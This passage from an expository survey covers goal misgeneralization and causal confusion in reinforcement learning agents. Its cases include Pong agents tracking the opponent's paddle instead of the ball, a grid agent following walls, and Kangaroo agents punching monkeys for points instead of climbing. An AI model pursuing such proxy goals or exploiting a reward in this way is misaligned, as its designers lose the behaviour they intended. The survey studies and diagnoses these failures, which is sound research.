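These metrics have done less well in later tests. *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning* (Luo, Ni and colleagues, 2025) compared five metric-based methods with SAC and DeepMDP, which use no metric, in 370 combinations of task and distraction. Deep Bisimulation for Control consistently came last. The best metric-based methods were SimSR on tasks where the agent received numerical measurements and RAP on tasks with images, but SAC and DeepMDP were strong competitors. The greyscale video backgrounds common in earlier work were hardly more difficult than a plain background.

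Much of the difference came from other parts of the methods. One was self-prediction, in which the encoder learns codes from which a model can predict the next code. Another was layer normalization, which rescales the numbers in each code to a common mean and spread. The average scores below, out of 1,000, are from tasks with noisy measurements:

| Task | DeepMDP | DeepMDP, normalized | Deep Bisimulation for Control, normalized | SimSR |
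|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finger, easy turn | 327 | 955 | 194 | 927 |
| Finger, hard turn | 168 | 926 | 96 | 885 |
| Walker, run | 348 | 776 | 343 | 761 |
| Quadruped, run | 381 | 891 | 291 | 847 |

With normalization, DeepMDP did about as well as SimSR. Deep Bisimulation for Control trains its encoder on the same two predictions as DeepMDP and adds the bisimulation metric, so the metric seems to have hurt performance in these tasks.

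Luo and colleagues also measured directly how well an encoder ignores distractions. Let Pos be the average distance between the codes of two observations that differ only in irrelevant noise, and Neg the average distance between the codes of two random observations. The denoising factor is

(Neg − Pos) / (Neg + Pos)

The score is 1 if noise has no effect on the code. An encoder trained on the metric alone filtered out some noise, but less than one trained on self-prediction alone. Adding the metric to self-prediction generally brought no improvement. Possible reasons why the theory doesn't carry over include errors in the learned dynamics model and the use of rewards collected under older policies. *PAMD* (2026) adds that results depend on how well the chosen distance between codes suits the behavioural distance it has to reproduce. Better approximations may therefore recover some of the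 promised benefit.

Even a perfect denoising factor would not solve the problem in CoinRun. The distractions in these 370 combinations change independently of the task and carry no information about reward, whereas the wall predicted reward perfectly. In ordinary levels, an encoder that tracked the wall and ignored the coin could score 1.

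## Agents that see objects and named concepts

Designers can choose an agent's features themselves by giving it a list of objects as input. For CoinRun, the list would have separate entries for the coin and the wall, each with its own position, even if the two were side by side in every training level. An agent with this object-centric input is a fairer test of causal perception than the original CoinRun agent, whose network may never have had a separate variable for the coin.

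The clearest test so far used Pong, the video game version of table tennis. The agent received the ball and its opponent's paddle as separate objects, but it still learned to move according to the paddle's position instead of the ball's.

### How a concept bottleneck agent works

The Pong agent builds on concept bottleneck models, which Koh and colleagues first studied systematically in 2020, for classifying images. These models first turn an input x into values for a short list of named concepts, c = g(x), and then compute the answer from those values alone, y = f(c). A classifier for cows and camels might first decide whether the animal has horns, has a hump and stands on grass. If it then calls a camel on a meadow a cow, a person can see which concept caused the mistake. But the bottleneck only keeps out information that the listed concepts don't capture, so a classifier with "stands on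 grass" on its list can still rely on the grass.

Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, extended the idea to agents that play Atari games. Games depend on how objects stand to each other, so their Successive Concept Bottleneck Agents, or SCoBots, add a layer for relations:

```
frames  ->  objects  ->  relations  ->  action
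```

The object extractor turns the latest frames into a list of objects. Each entry gives the object's class, current and previous positions, height, width, colour and orientation. In the experiments, a tool called OCAtari read this information from the game's memory, so the list had almost no errors.

The relation extractor applies a set of functions to the list, such as the vertical distance between two objects or the speed of a single object. People write these functions, and training does not change them.

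The action selector starts as a small neural network that learns by reinforcement to choose actions from the relations. An algorithm called VIPER then distils the network into a decision tree, which becomes the agent's policy. The tree selects an action through a series of yes-or-no tests. In a skiing game, for example, one path through the tree steers right because the left flag is more than 15 pixels away horizontally.

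A person can change any layer because its contents are readable. Delfosse and colleagues "guided" some agents by removing objects, properties, relations or actions they considered unimportant, and by adding rewards based on relations. On nine Atari games, SCoBots generally scored about as well as pixel-based agents trained with the same algorithm, or better. Making agents decide through named concepts therefore generally lowered scores little, if at all, in these games.

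### The Pong shortcut

Pong's causal rules, which a method called COMET can extract, are simple. The agent scores by getting the ball past its opponent, and it has to move its own paddle to wherever the ball arrives. The game's built-in opponent follows the ball up and down with a small delay:

```
opponent's paddle  <-  ball  ->  right place for the agent's paddle
```

The opponent's paddle is a spurious feature for deciding where the agent should move, because shifting it while the ball was flying towards the agent would not change where the ball arrived. In ordinary play, however, it is an excellent guide, because its height closely matches the ball's. Delfosse and colleagues had a random player play for 100,000 frames and recorded both heights every ten frames. The Pearson correlation was 99.6% and the Spearman correlation, which compares ranks, was 99.5%.

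Nobody seems to have noticed the problem until they read a SCoBot's decision tree. The tree chose moves by testing the vertical distance between the two paddles, largely without using the ball's position. The ball flickers on the screen, so the opponent's paddle may have been a more reliable cue.

To check this reading, they tested the trained agents in a version of Pong where the opponent was invisible but still played. This version came from HackAtari, a tool that alters Atari games by changing values in their memory. Both the SCoBots and the pixel-based agents fell to the level of random play.

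Saliency maps had not revealed the problem. These maps highlight the parts of the screen that most influence an agent's action, and for the pixel-based agents they had highlighted both paddles and the ball. This was consistent with sound play, since a good player watches all three. A saliency map shows only where the important pixels are, so it couldn't show that the agent used the opponent's paddle to decide where to put its own.

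Removing the opponent from the list of objects and training new agents fixed the problem. The new agents could play whether or not the opponent was visible. In the ordinary game they averaged 17.5 out of a maximum of 21, compared with 17.2 for the SCoBots that saw the opponent. They won largely with steep shots that the opponent had trouble reaching.

This is good evidence that separate variables are not enough. The first SCoBot had separate variables for the ball and the opponent's paddle, but it still learned the same kind of shortcut as the pixel-based agents. Its structure made the fault visible and easy to correct, which is an advantage over a pixel-based network. But the tree only showed which relation the agent used, and people had to use their knowledge of Pong to recognize that it was the wrong one.

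It is less certain that the agent had the wrong goal. Its behaviour fits both "keep level with the opponent's paddle" and "return the ball, which is wherever the opponent's paddle is". The first is a proxy goal, while the second is the intended goal combined with a bad way of locating the ball. Both agents would fail if the opponent were hidden. They would also fail in another HackAtari version, in which a lazy opponent stops moving once it has returned the ball, because they would line up with a motionless paddle. A better causal model alone could fix the second agent, whose goal is already to return the ball, but it would not correct the first agent's goal.

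### Reading a policy from its tree

A tree distilled from a trained network can be a poor copy of it. *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (Marton, Grams and colleagues, 2024) measured the difference on standard control tasks. In one, the agent has to swing up a pendulum and balance it, and scores nearer zero are better. A neural network scored −191, while a small tree distilled from a network scored −1,251. Anyone who read that tree to learn what the network does would be studying a much worse policy.

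The SYMPOL method avoids the copying step by training the decision tree directly with reinforcement learning. It scored −323 on the pendulum. With redundant branches removed, its trees averaged about 50 nodes, few enough for a person to read.

One of these trees exposed a shortcut in DistShift, a small grid world where the agent must avoid lava and reach a goal square. During training, the goal was always in the top right corner and the lava never moved. SYMPOL's tree solved the task every time, but its tests amounted to keeping an empty square on the agent's left, which in this grid means following the wall, and not stepping into lava. Marton and colleagues concluded from the tree that the agent had not learned the task. They then tested it with the goal and the lava in random places, and it got stuck. Other kinds of policy failed in the same way, but nobody could have predicted this by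 looking at their weights.

They call this goal misgeneralization, but it is a borderline case. The agent kept obeying its rules after the change, which suggests a proxy goal. But it got stuck, so unlike the CoinRun agent, it lost some competence.

Retraining with random goal and lava positions solved the problem, as varied training had in CoinRun, and the new tree contained tests for the goal square. The original tree had made it possible to see that the agent needed retraining without first running it on a changed grid.

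Cao, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Kintsugi*, go further by automating the repair. Their agents act on a knowledge base of typed rules about objects, such as what an action requires and what to do when it fails. After a batch of attempts, a language model uses the records to identify a rule that may be at fault and propose a single edit. When one agent kept trying to put an object into a closed cabinet, the edit added a rule to open the cabinet first. Kintsugi accepts an edit only if the agent does no worse on a protected set of other cases and, on the failed cases, either does better or does equally well with fewer wasted steps. The deployed agent runs without the language model.

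On ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text, the finished rules succeeded in every game. Cao and colleagues did not test for goal misgeneralization. Their acceptance test would miss a rule that served a proxy goal if the checking cases did not distinguish that goal from the intended one, though a person who read the rule might still object to it.

### When the reward is at fault

Delfosse and colleagues also corrected an agent in Kangaroo, a game in which a mother kangaroo has to climb to the top floor and free her joey from monkeys. Agents tended to stay on the bottom floor and punch monkeys, which earned more points than climbing. As in the Pong case, the agents didn't do what people wanted, but here the fault was in the reward. They also misbehaved in the training game itself, so this was not goal misgeneralization.

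The remedy was therefore a new reward for moving the kangaroo up and, depending on the floor, left or right towards the next ladder. Agents guided by this reward completed the level. They also scored more points on average than the unguided SCoBots (4,050 against 2,777), so the unguided agents may have explored too little as well as having a bad reward.

Named concepts make such rewards easy to write but do not make them correct. In the skiing game, an agent has to pass between pairs of flags, and the original reward for doing so arrives only at the end of the run. Delfosse and colleagues first added a reward based on a clear concept, the skier's horizontal distances to the next two flags, but the agent learned to stop between the flags and stay there. It skied the course only after they added a second reward for downhill speed.

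### Simplified games

Pong and DistShift are single cases. In 2025, HackAtari's developers made a broader comparison by testing agents on modified versions of 15 Atari games without retraining them. Many of the modifications made a game easier, for instance by removing the monkeys from Kangaroo. The agents' performance collapsed on these easier versions. More than 120 people also took part, and their performance did not collapse.

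IMPALA, a pixel-based agent, lost over half of its performance on 10 of the 15 games. SCoBots lost about 20% overall and less than 30% on 9 of the 15. Colour changes hurt them little, as expected of agents that base decisions on distances and speeds, but gameplay changes did reduce their performance. Using objects and relations therefore helped considerably but did not make the agents robust in general.

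This pattern only partly supports the causal account. An agent that ignores colour has discarded a feature that never mattered, just as the invariant representations discarded video backgrounds. Changes to gameplay are more like moving the coin, because they alter which objects go together, and the benefit was much less reliable under those changes.

Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026), in *JAXtari*, have since rebuilt more than 45 Atari games so that such tests are quick to write and run. The games provide object lists directly, and a researcher can swap the positions of ladders or turn a bonus into a penalty with a few lines of code. On 15 of the games, pixel-based agents performed worse under most modifications, including ones that simplified the game or changed sprites without affecting gameplay. Training for 100 million steps takes under an hour from pixels and under 17 minutes from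 object lists. That speed could matter more for goal misgeneralization than the object lists, because it makes varying many features of a game during training practical.

### Masks, lists and relative positions

Object-centric agents do not always beat pixel-based ones, even in Pong. Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention*, compared ways of presenting the same objects. Their masks keep the image format but blank out the background. An object mask leaves each object's own pixels in place, a binary mask replaces each object with a white box, a class mask gives every class of object one colour, and "planes" put each class in a separate image. The alternative is a list of numbers for each object's position and other properties, much like the one a SCoBot starts from. All agents trained on ordinary Pong:

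| Input | Ordinary Pong | Lazy opponent | Hidden opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain pixels | 21.00 | −4.38 | not given |
| Object masks | 21.00 | 20.00 | 21.00 |
| Binary masks | 21.00 | 11.25 | 21.00 |
| Class masks | 21.00 | 8.25 | 21.00 |
| Planes | 21.00 | 12.44 | 21.00 |
| List of numbers | 21.00 | −21.00 | −20.88 |

The agent with the list lost every point against the lazy opponent and did worse than the agent with plain pixels. With object masks, the shortcut almost disappeared, even though the opponent was still there. Blüml and colleagues suggest that this is because the network that reads the masks combines neighbouring pixels first. The ball touches the agent's paddle whenever the agent returns it, so the network readily connects the two, while the opponent is on the far side of the screen. A list lacks this spatial cue because the ball's height and the opponent's height are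 just two numbers in it.

If they are right, a built-in preference for nearby causes succeeded where separate variables had failed. That preference happens to suit Pong, but in CoinRun it would not favour the coin over the wall beside it. Blüml and colleagues found that the effect did not carry over consistently to other games. In Freeway, where a chicken crosses a busy road, agents with masks did much worse once the cars behaved differently.

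Masks can also delete something the agent needs. In Riverraid, where the player flies along a river, the masks remove the river. All the agents scored about 8,000 in the ordinary game, but in a version with a straight river the pixel-based agent scored 6,689 and the agents with masks scored only 2,700 to 2,930. Adding object planes to the raw pixels may be a compromise. According to the abstract of the later paper *Do Object Channels Improve Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning?* (Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues, 2026), planes of this kind substantially improve robustness to changed games, and combining them with pixels works better than using pixels alone.

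Part of the weakness of lists comes from how they record positions. Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, replaced positions on the screen with positions relative to one chosen object, the anchor, which in most games was the player. If the whole scene shifts by c, an object at p and an anchor at a keep the same relative position:

(p + c) − (a + c) = p − a

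The agent therefore cannot react to the shift, and it needs to learn only once what to do about a reward five pixels to its right. They trained agents on ordinary Atari games and measured how much performance they lost on HackAtari's versions and on shifted screens:

| Agent | Loss on HackAtari | Loss on shifted screens |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 7% | 88% |
| Simple network, screen positions | 62% | 44% |
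| Simple network, relative positions | 7% | 5% |
| Transformer, screen positions | 30% | 50% |
| Transformer, relative positions | 4% | about 1% |

Agents given object lists with screen positions were far less robust to HackAtari's changes than agents given pixels. Relative positions removed that disadvantage but gave hardly any advantage over pixels. The 7% loss for pixels can't be compared directly with IMPALA's larger losses, because Derstroff and colleagues used different agents and only ten games, and averaged only the middle half of the results. That average is stable, but it can hide a total failure in one or two games, such as one caused by a shortcut like the one in Pong.

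The anchor also has to be the right object. In a game of tag, an agent caught its target 22.4 times per episode when the anchor was the agent's own figure and 20.7 times when it was the target. With a fixed landmark as the anchor, it made 1.4 catches, and with an irrelevant moving object, 0.7. Derstroff and colleagues chose the anchors by hand, so the knowledge of which objects matter again came from people. Relative positions would not determine whether an agent learns to pursue the coin or the wall either, since in training the two are always equally far from the player.

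### What the named concepts depend on

Nearly all these results assume that the agent receives a correct list of objects. SCoBots and the agents with relative positions got theirs from the game's memory, but a robot in a kitchen or a car on a road has no such source. Delfosse and colleagues tested the neural-network version of their agents with a less accurate list, where each object had a 5% chance of going undetected and positions were typically off by about three pixels. Results worsened noticeably only in Kangaroo. This is encouraging, but those errors were random, and an object extractor trained on CoinRun levels could make a systematic error, such as treating a coin and the wall it touches as one object.

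For decision trees, the relations between objects matter as much as the objects. Without the relations, SCoBots with decision trees did worse on six of the nine games, whereas a neural network could usually learn them from the objects. Someone has to choose the right relations in advance, and for some tasks a list of objects is the wrong description. Delfosse and colleagues give the example of Ms. Pac-Man, where the agent needs to know the layout of a maze. Marton (2026), in *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent*, notes that tree-based models also have trouble with images and text, which most advanced AI systems work with.

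A named concept can also carry information that its name doesn't describe. Suppose an extractor and an action selector train together, and the extractor's report of the coin's column only has to be correct when rounded to the nearest whole number. The extractor could report 5.10 when the coin is in column 5 and the wall is in column 10. A person would read this as "the coin is in column 5", but the action selector could use the decimals to find the wall. SCoBots avoid this because their extractor and relation functions are fixed before the action selector starts to learn.

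Fixed concepts can still reveal information that a person has tried to remove. If the designers had deleted the opponent's height in Pong but kept its vertical distance from the ball, a network could have calculated the opponent's height from that distance and the ball's height. Removing the opponent from every relation prevents this, but it also removes information that a player could legitimately use to aim away from the opponent.

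### Telling a wrong goal from a lost skill

An agent's score can fall after a modification for reasons other than a proxy goal. For example, if an agent learned to earn its points in Kangaroo by punching monkeys, its score will collapse in a version without monkeys because there is nothing left to punch. This collapse reveals a badly specified reward, but in a table of results it would look the same as one caused by a shortcut or a loss of skill. The JAXtari paper by Delfosse and colleagues warns that some modifications change the objective, the difficulty or the best policy, and recommends reporting each kind separately.

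Even a well-chosen modification may not show why an agent failed if the score is the only measurement. In Pong, the agent with the list of numbers scored −21 against the lazy opponent, close to a random player's −20.7. It may have followed the motionless paddle closely or moved without any pattern. Recording the heights of both paddles in each frame would show which. Koch and colleagues collected this kind of evidence in CoinRun by counting deaths and missed coins separately.

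Object lists make these records easy to keep because they already contain the positions of the paddles, the ball and everything else. A researcher can move one object at a time and measure which one the agent follows. This works even if the agent is an ordinary network that sees only pixels, as long as the researcher has the list.

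## Learning causes from observation and from intervention

An agent could test its surroundings in the same way, by changing one thing at a time and observing what happens. Many agents instead learn from recordings in which someone else made all the choices, so they can easily mistake an effect for a cause.

In imitation learning, an agent learns to act by copying an expert. Its simplest form, behavioural cloning, trains a network to predict the expert's action from what the expert saw. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of two networks that learn to drive from a person's driving. One is given images of the windshield and dashboard, and the other is given the same images with the dashboard covered. A light on the dashboard comes on when the driver brakes. Both networks fit the recorded actions well, but only the one without the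 dashboard drives well. The other has learned to brake when the light is on, but the light comes on only after the car brakes. This is an example of causal confusion, in which a learner relies on correlates of the right action or reward instead of its causes.

### Why more input can make a policy worse

Suppose a recording has 100 frames, and the driver brakes in frames 41 to 60 because a pedestrian is crossing. The light in each frame shows what the driver did one frame earlier. A network that copies the light is wrong only in frames 41 and 61, so it is right 98% of the time. A network that brakes when it detects a pedestrian might get a few more frames wrong, because pedestrians are small and sometimes hidden. It would then score lower on the recording, but on the road it would brake for pedestrians. The network that copies the light would never brake, because the light comes on only after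 the car has braked.

The light is on in 20 frames, and the driver brakes in 19 of them. If somebody rewired the light to stay on, the driver would still brake in only 20 frames out of 100:

P(brake | light on) = 0.95

P(brake | do(light on)) = 0.20

Testing the network on more recordings does not reveal the problem, because the expert was driving in those too. The correlation fails only when the network's own actions determine what it sees next.

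De Haan and colleagues cite an earlier driving experiment in the video game GTA V that had the same problem. Networks that also received the car's past positions predicted held-out driving better (a perplexity of 0.834 against 0.989, where lower is better), but they drove little more than half as far and had nearly twice as many collisions. In their own experiments, de Haan and colleagues added the previous action to the networks' input in five control tasks and games, for example as a small number in the corner of the Atari screen. Networks with this extra input either needed many more demonstrations to do as well as networks without it or never did as well. In Pong, the extra input improved predictions of the expert's moves but lowered the score.

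These failures look more like lost competence than a wrong goal, since nothing suggests a car that never brakes is pursuing a different goal. But they show that a learner can observe the cause and still rely on something correlated with it instead.

Kori and Russo (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models*, explain that, under the usual assumptions, observation determines a causal graph only up to a class of graphs that imply the same statistical independences. The pump with a faulty switch and the pump with a faulty light belong to the same class, so observation alone can't distinguish them. Recording actions as well does not always help. If drivers brake when they notice ice that the camera can't see, the recordings will show skids after braking, and a model might predict that braking causes skids. To rule out this error, Kori and Russo require either that the actions were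 random or that no unmeasured factor influences both the action and its outcome.

### Searching for the expert's reasons

De Haan and colleagues' remedy is to learn a policy for every possible set of causes and then find out which set is right. Each candidate graph is a list G with one entry per feature, 1 if the feature influences the expert's action and 0 if it doesn't. With n features there are 2ⁿ such lists, and a single network covers them all:

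```
action = f( features × G , G )
```

The multiplication sets the excluded features to zero. During training, the algorithm draws a new G at random for each example, so the network learns to imitate the expert as well as it can from whichever features it gets. The algorithm then chooses G in one of two ways:

- **Asking the expert.** The agent collects situations by acting, picks those where the policies for different graphs disagree most, and asks the expert what to do there. The best graph is the one whose policy agrees most with the answers.
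- **Acting and observing reward.** The agent picks a graph, follows its policy for a whole episode and records the total reward. A linear regression estimates how much each feature adds to the reward, and the agent tries the promising features more often.

The regression is necessary because 30 features already give more than a billion graphs.

On two simple control tasks, agents that acted and observed the reward identified the true causes and performed nearly as well as networks that never saw the previous action. On one of these tasks, a simulated hopping robot, this took tens of episodes, while a rival imitation method needed about 1,500. In the Atari games Pong and UpNDown, the agents matched those networks except for a loss in performance from compressing the images. Asking the expert helped on the control tasks but not on Atari, and de Haan and colleagues suspect this is because agreement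 with an expert is an imperfect proxy for reward.

The search also needs features that correspond to separate things in the world. When the researchers mixed the three inputs of one task together, the score fell from −137 to −145 with reward and from −140 to −165 with expert answers. A learner can't discard the brake light if every feature contains a bit of it, so this is direct, if modest, evidence for causal representations. But de Haan and colleagues had added most of the misleading features themselves, and they had not yet tried the method on realistic driving.

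Later methods need less feedback because they start with more knowledge or control. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) deals only with imitators that copy the previous action. Because the researchers know in advance which correlate to remove, their imitator never has to act during training. Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, use the fact that an experimenter can usually choose a system's starting state. Their algorithm hides misleading features without using rewards or asking the expert further questions, and they prove that, under certain assumptions, it never hides a true cause of the expert's actions.

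### Habits that create their own correlations

Agents that learn by acting face their own version of the problem, which Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023) call policy confounding in *Bad Habits*. An agent's policy influences both what it has already seen and what it sees next, so it can create correlations that hold only along the agent's usual paths.

The main example is a maze with a green goal and a purple goal at the far end. At the start, the agent sees a green or purple signal. Its reward is +1 for reaching the goal of that colour and -1 for reaching the other, with a small penalty for each step. It always sees its own position and can remember the signal. A trained agent takes an upper path after a green signal and a lower path after a purple one. From then on it can forget the signal, because its position indicates the colour.

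| How the agent came to the green goal | Reward there |
|---|---|
| By its usual path | always 1 |
| Somebody put it there, do(position = green goal) | 1 after a green signal, −1 after a purple one |

To test this, Suau and colleagues trained agents with PPO, a standard algorithm that learns only from runs of the current policy. They then put ice in the middle of the maze, which pushed agents from the upper row to the lower one and vice versa. An agent that relies only on position would then head for the wrong goal. Early in training, the average return over ten agents rose in both mazes. Once the agents had settled on their two paths, the return stayed high in the ordinary maze but fell in the icy one.

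In a second test, the researchers traced the cause by changing only the colour of the signal in the agent's memory and measuring how much its action probabilities changed. After 10,000 training steps, the agents had learned to use the signal, and its colour strongly affected their action probabilities near the goals. After 100,000 steps, they had stopped using it there, and the colour mattered only at the start.

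In CoinRun, the level generator created the correlation between the wall and the coin, whereas here the agent's own behaviour created the correlation between position and colour, which were unconnected in the environment. So an agent's experience can become narrow as it improves, even if designers provide varied levels.

More varied experience helped. DQN, which also learns from stored experience, did well in the icy maze when it kept its last 100,000 steps, many of them from older policies, but got worse when it kept only 10,000. Replacing 20% of the PPO agent's actions with random ones also prevented the decline. Random actions failed in another task, where the agent has to pick up a key at one end of a corridor and open a door at the other, probably because a few random steps rarely bring an agent to the door without the key.

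*Breaking Habits*, a follow-up by Suau (2025), proposes giving rare experiences more weight. Many algorithms adjust a policy in proportion to an action's advantage, which is its value minus the average value the agent expects in that situation. Suppose an agent has the key in 99% of its visits to the last cell before the door, always moves right there, and represents only its position. Ignoring step penalties, moving right is worth 1 with the key and 0 without it, so the agent expects 0.99.

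| Visit | Share of visits | Value of moving right | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the key | 99% | 1 | 0.01 |
| Without the key | 1% | 0 | −0.99 |

If training uses the plain values, every ordinary visit strengthens the habit and the rare visit does nothing to weaken it. With advantages, a visit without the key counts 99 times as much as one with it. In general, the advantage equals

(1 − p) × (value − average value of the alternatives)

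where p is the probability of that exact state and action among all those the agent's representation treats as the same. In three simple environments, agents trained with advantages coped with unusual paths, and agents trained with plain values did not. This cannot be a complete remedy, since PPO normally uses advantages too and still failed in the icy maze. Suau found that details such as the number of examples per update can change what an agent learns to represent. And no weighting can help with a situation that never occurs.

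It is unclear whether the agent in the icy maze has a wrong goal or a wrong idea of which signal it saw. There was a similar uncertainty about the Pong agents that followed the opponent's paddle. The reward could correct either mistake, because the maze agent loses a point when it strays onto the other path and ignores the signal.

### COMET and the opponent's paddle

A causal model might avoid such shortcuts if an agent could learn the environment's true rules. Dillies, Blüml and colleagues (2025), in *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model*, try to recover these rules for Atari games with a method called COMET. It has an unusual advantage, which is access to the game's memory:

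1. Record a game, saving the picture and the contents of memory at each step.
2. Find the objects in each picture.
3. Match each object's properties to memory cells. For example, the ball's height might equal one cell minus 14.
4. Find a formula for how each of these cells changes and when. If the formula involves a new cell, such as one for the ball's speed, find a formula for that cell too, and continue until no new cells appear.
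5. Ask a language model to label the cells.

Steps 3 and 4 use symbolic regression, which searches through possible formulas for one that fits the data and is also simple. From about 8,000 steps of a person playing Pong, COMET correctly found the cells for the ball's horizontal and vertical speed. But it also used the ball's vertical speed as the speed of the opponent's paddle. (The paper calls this the "player's speed" at one point, but the explanation that follows concerns the opponent, which the game moves.)

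The opponent actually compares its height with the ball's and moves towards the ball. That rule requires a comparison and a condition, while "the paddle moves at the ball's speed" requires only one memory cell and is right in the vast majority of steps, so the regression produced the simpler rule.

An intervention would expose the mistake. If someone put the ball above the opponent's paddle and made it travel downwards, COMET's rule would predict that the paddle moves down, but the true rule would predict that it moves up. Dillies and colleagues propose similar interventions, in which the algorithm alters the ball's speed and checks whether the rule for the paddle changes directly. They also suggest letting a language model use common sense to choose between rules.

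The same remedy works for a smaller error in Freeway, a game in which a chicken crosses a road. One memory cell holds −1 until the game ends, and COMET used that cell instead of the constant −1 in its formula for the cars' movement. The formula fits every recorded step, but when the researchers changed the cell's value, the cars' speed did not change. The researchers made these interventions by hand to check the model and had not yet built them into COMET.

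COMET was given exact objects and the complete internal state of the game, which is better data than almost any real agent will have. It still treated a correlate as a cause, because it favors simple rules and a simple rule can be false. The CoinRun agent may have learned "move right" for a similar reason.

### Object-centric world models in 2025 and 2026

Newer world models learn to represent objects from video, without access to a game's memory. In the papers on two of these models, "causal" means something weaker than the effect of an intervention.

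*Causal-JEPA* (Nam, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) divides each video frame into a few slots, ideally one per object. During training, it hides some objects' recent history, except for one early frame that identifies them, and uses the other objects to predict what is missing. This discourages it from predicting an object's motion just by extending its past path. Nam and colleagues use "causal" to mean predictive dependencies that stay stable when objects are hidden this way, and they do not claim to identify true causes.

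The test used CLEVRER, a set of videos of colliding objects with questions, some of which ask what would have happened under different circumstances. Hiding four of the seven slots raised accuracy on these counterfactual questions from 47.7% to 68.8%. But with a different network for finding the objects, hiding two slots worked best, and hiding four was worse than hiding none.

In a second test, a simulated robot had to push an object into a target position. Causal-JEPA succeeded in 88.7% of attempts, compared with 76.0% for the same model without hidden objects and 91.3% for a model that used about 100 times as much input. It also planned more than eight times faster than the model with more input. But the planner was given a description of the desired final state and searched for actions whose predicted result came closest to it, so the robot had no opportunity to learn a wrong goal.

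Hiding an object from a model also differs from moving it in the world. A model trained to infer the position of a hidden ball in Pong could do so well from the opponent's paddle, and in ordinary CoinRun levels it could locate a hidden coin exactly from the wall. This training could therefore strengthen the model's reliance on the correlations that mislead agents. Nam and colleagues acknowledge that the variables their model uses may be informative only because of a hidden common cause.

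Nishimoto and Matsubara (2026), in *Object-Centric World Models for Causality-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, built a complete agent, STICA. It learns slots and a world model from its own experience, and practises on sequences that the world model generates. For each slot, a small network estimates a "causality score" between 0 and 1, and the agent attends more to slots with high scores. Nishimoto and Matsubara say they don't mean causality in the sense of causal inference.

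STICA achieved an average return of 12.4 on eight tasks in which a simulated robot had to reach a green area or press a green button among other objects. The next best method, DreamerV3, averaged 10.2. STICA also had the highest success rate on three other tasks, but it succeeded only 33% of the time on the hardest, which was pushing an object to a fixed place. It did considerably worse without the causality scores. Attention maps showed that the part of the network that estimates future reward attended almost only to the target.

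This is what one would hope to see in an agent that pursues the right object, but it doesn't establish the agent's goal. Both groups' results concern prediction and control, and neither group ran a test that separated the intended goal from a proxy. Nishimoto and Matsubara measured return and success on the tasks the agent had trained on. In the button tasks, for example, the target was always green. To find out whether STICA pursues buttons or green things, they would have to offer it a green obstacle and a button of another colour, as Koch and colleagues did with the yellow star and the red gem.

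### Interventions that separate rival goals

An agent could correct COMET's mistake about the paddle without help, because the game determines how the paddle moves and the agent can observe this by moving the ball. No such experiment can reveal whether CoinRun's designers wanted the agent to reach the coin or the wall. Kori and Russo's definition of a causal world model separates the utility from the causal graph and the rules of change.

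Suppose an agent considers the coin and the wall equally likely to be the intended goal. An observation should change these odds as follows:

```
new odds = old odds × P(observation | goal is the coin)
                      / P(observation | goal is the wall)
```

If the agent moves the coin and sees only that the wall stays where it was, the observation is equally likely under both goals, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. Suppose instead that the agent stops at the moved coin and gets a signal that is right 95% of the time about whether it has reached the intended goal. If the signal is positive, the ratio is 0.95/0.05 = 19 in favor of the coin. If the coin were still at the wall, a positive signal would be equally likely under both goals, and the ratio would again be 1. To learn which goal is intended, the agent needs feedback about that goal in a situation where the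 two goals conflict.

The successful methods above had both situations where the candidate policies or goals lead to different behavior and feedback on that behavior. De Haan and colleagues' agents tried policies that behaved differently and received expert answers or rewards. Langosco and colleagues found that placing coins randomly helped in CoinRun, because the game still rewarded the agent for reaching them. De Haan and colleagues' search would not be able to choose between the coin and the wall on ordinary CoinRun levels, because the two goals never conflict there.

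In an experiment by Armstrong and colleagues, unrewarded levels with moved coins were enough to identify two possible goals, but a person had to choose between them. After ordinary training, the agent explored 50 of these levels. From this experience, their proprietary algorithm, ACE, produced two hypotheses about the reward, one for the coin and one for the right end of the level. An agent that pursued the average of the two got the coin in 65.4% of test levels, compared with 59.1% for the standard agent. A person then looked at one picture for each hypothesis and chose the coin. After further training on that hypothesis, the agent got the coin in 71.7% of levels.

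An agent that can ask for help also has to recognize when the goals conflict. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024), a CoinRun agent handed control to an expert whenever it was unsure which action to take. The expert was a second agent trained with randomly placed coins. Help improved the results, but the agent mostly asked after reaching the right wall, when it had already passed the coin. Asking at random moments worked better than asking when unsure.

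To see what a good rule for calling the expert would look like, Trinh and colleagues trained two more networks directly on the test levels to decide when to call. One received the screen as input and called the expert in 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The other received only the original agent's internal features and called in 6.1% of steps with the coin present and 13.4% without it, mostly near ledges. Those features apparently contained no information about the coin. A separate variable for the coin would have helped this agent call the expert in time, though the expert would still have had to show it where to go.

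## How preference learning arrives at the wrong reward

Few agents have an expert available to show them where to go. Showing people two recordings of an agent's behaviour and asking which is better usually costs less. A reward model learns to score behaviour from many such answers, and the agent then trains on those scores. Chatbot developers call this method reinforcement learning from human feedback. A causal model of human preferences would be most obviously useful here, because the reward model must work out which features of the behaviour people cared about.

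Most of these methods use the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula for the chance that a person prefers run B to run A:

P(B preferred to A) = exp(r(B)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

Here r(A) is the total reward that the reward model gives to run A. If r(B) = 3 and r(A) = 1, the predicted probability that a person prefers B is e³/(e³ + e¹) ≈ 0.88. Rewards of 13 and 11 give the same probability, since only the difference matters. Training adjusts the reward model to make people's actual answers as probable as possible.

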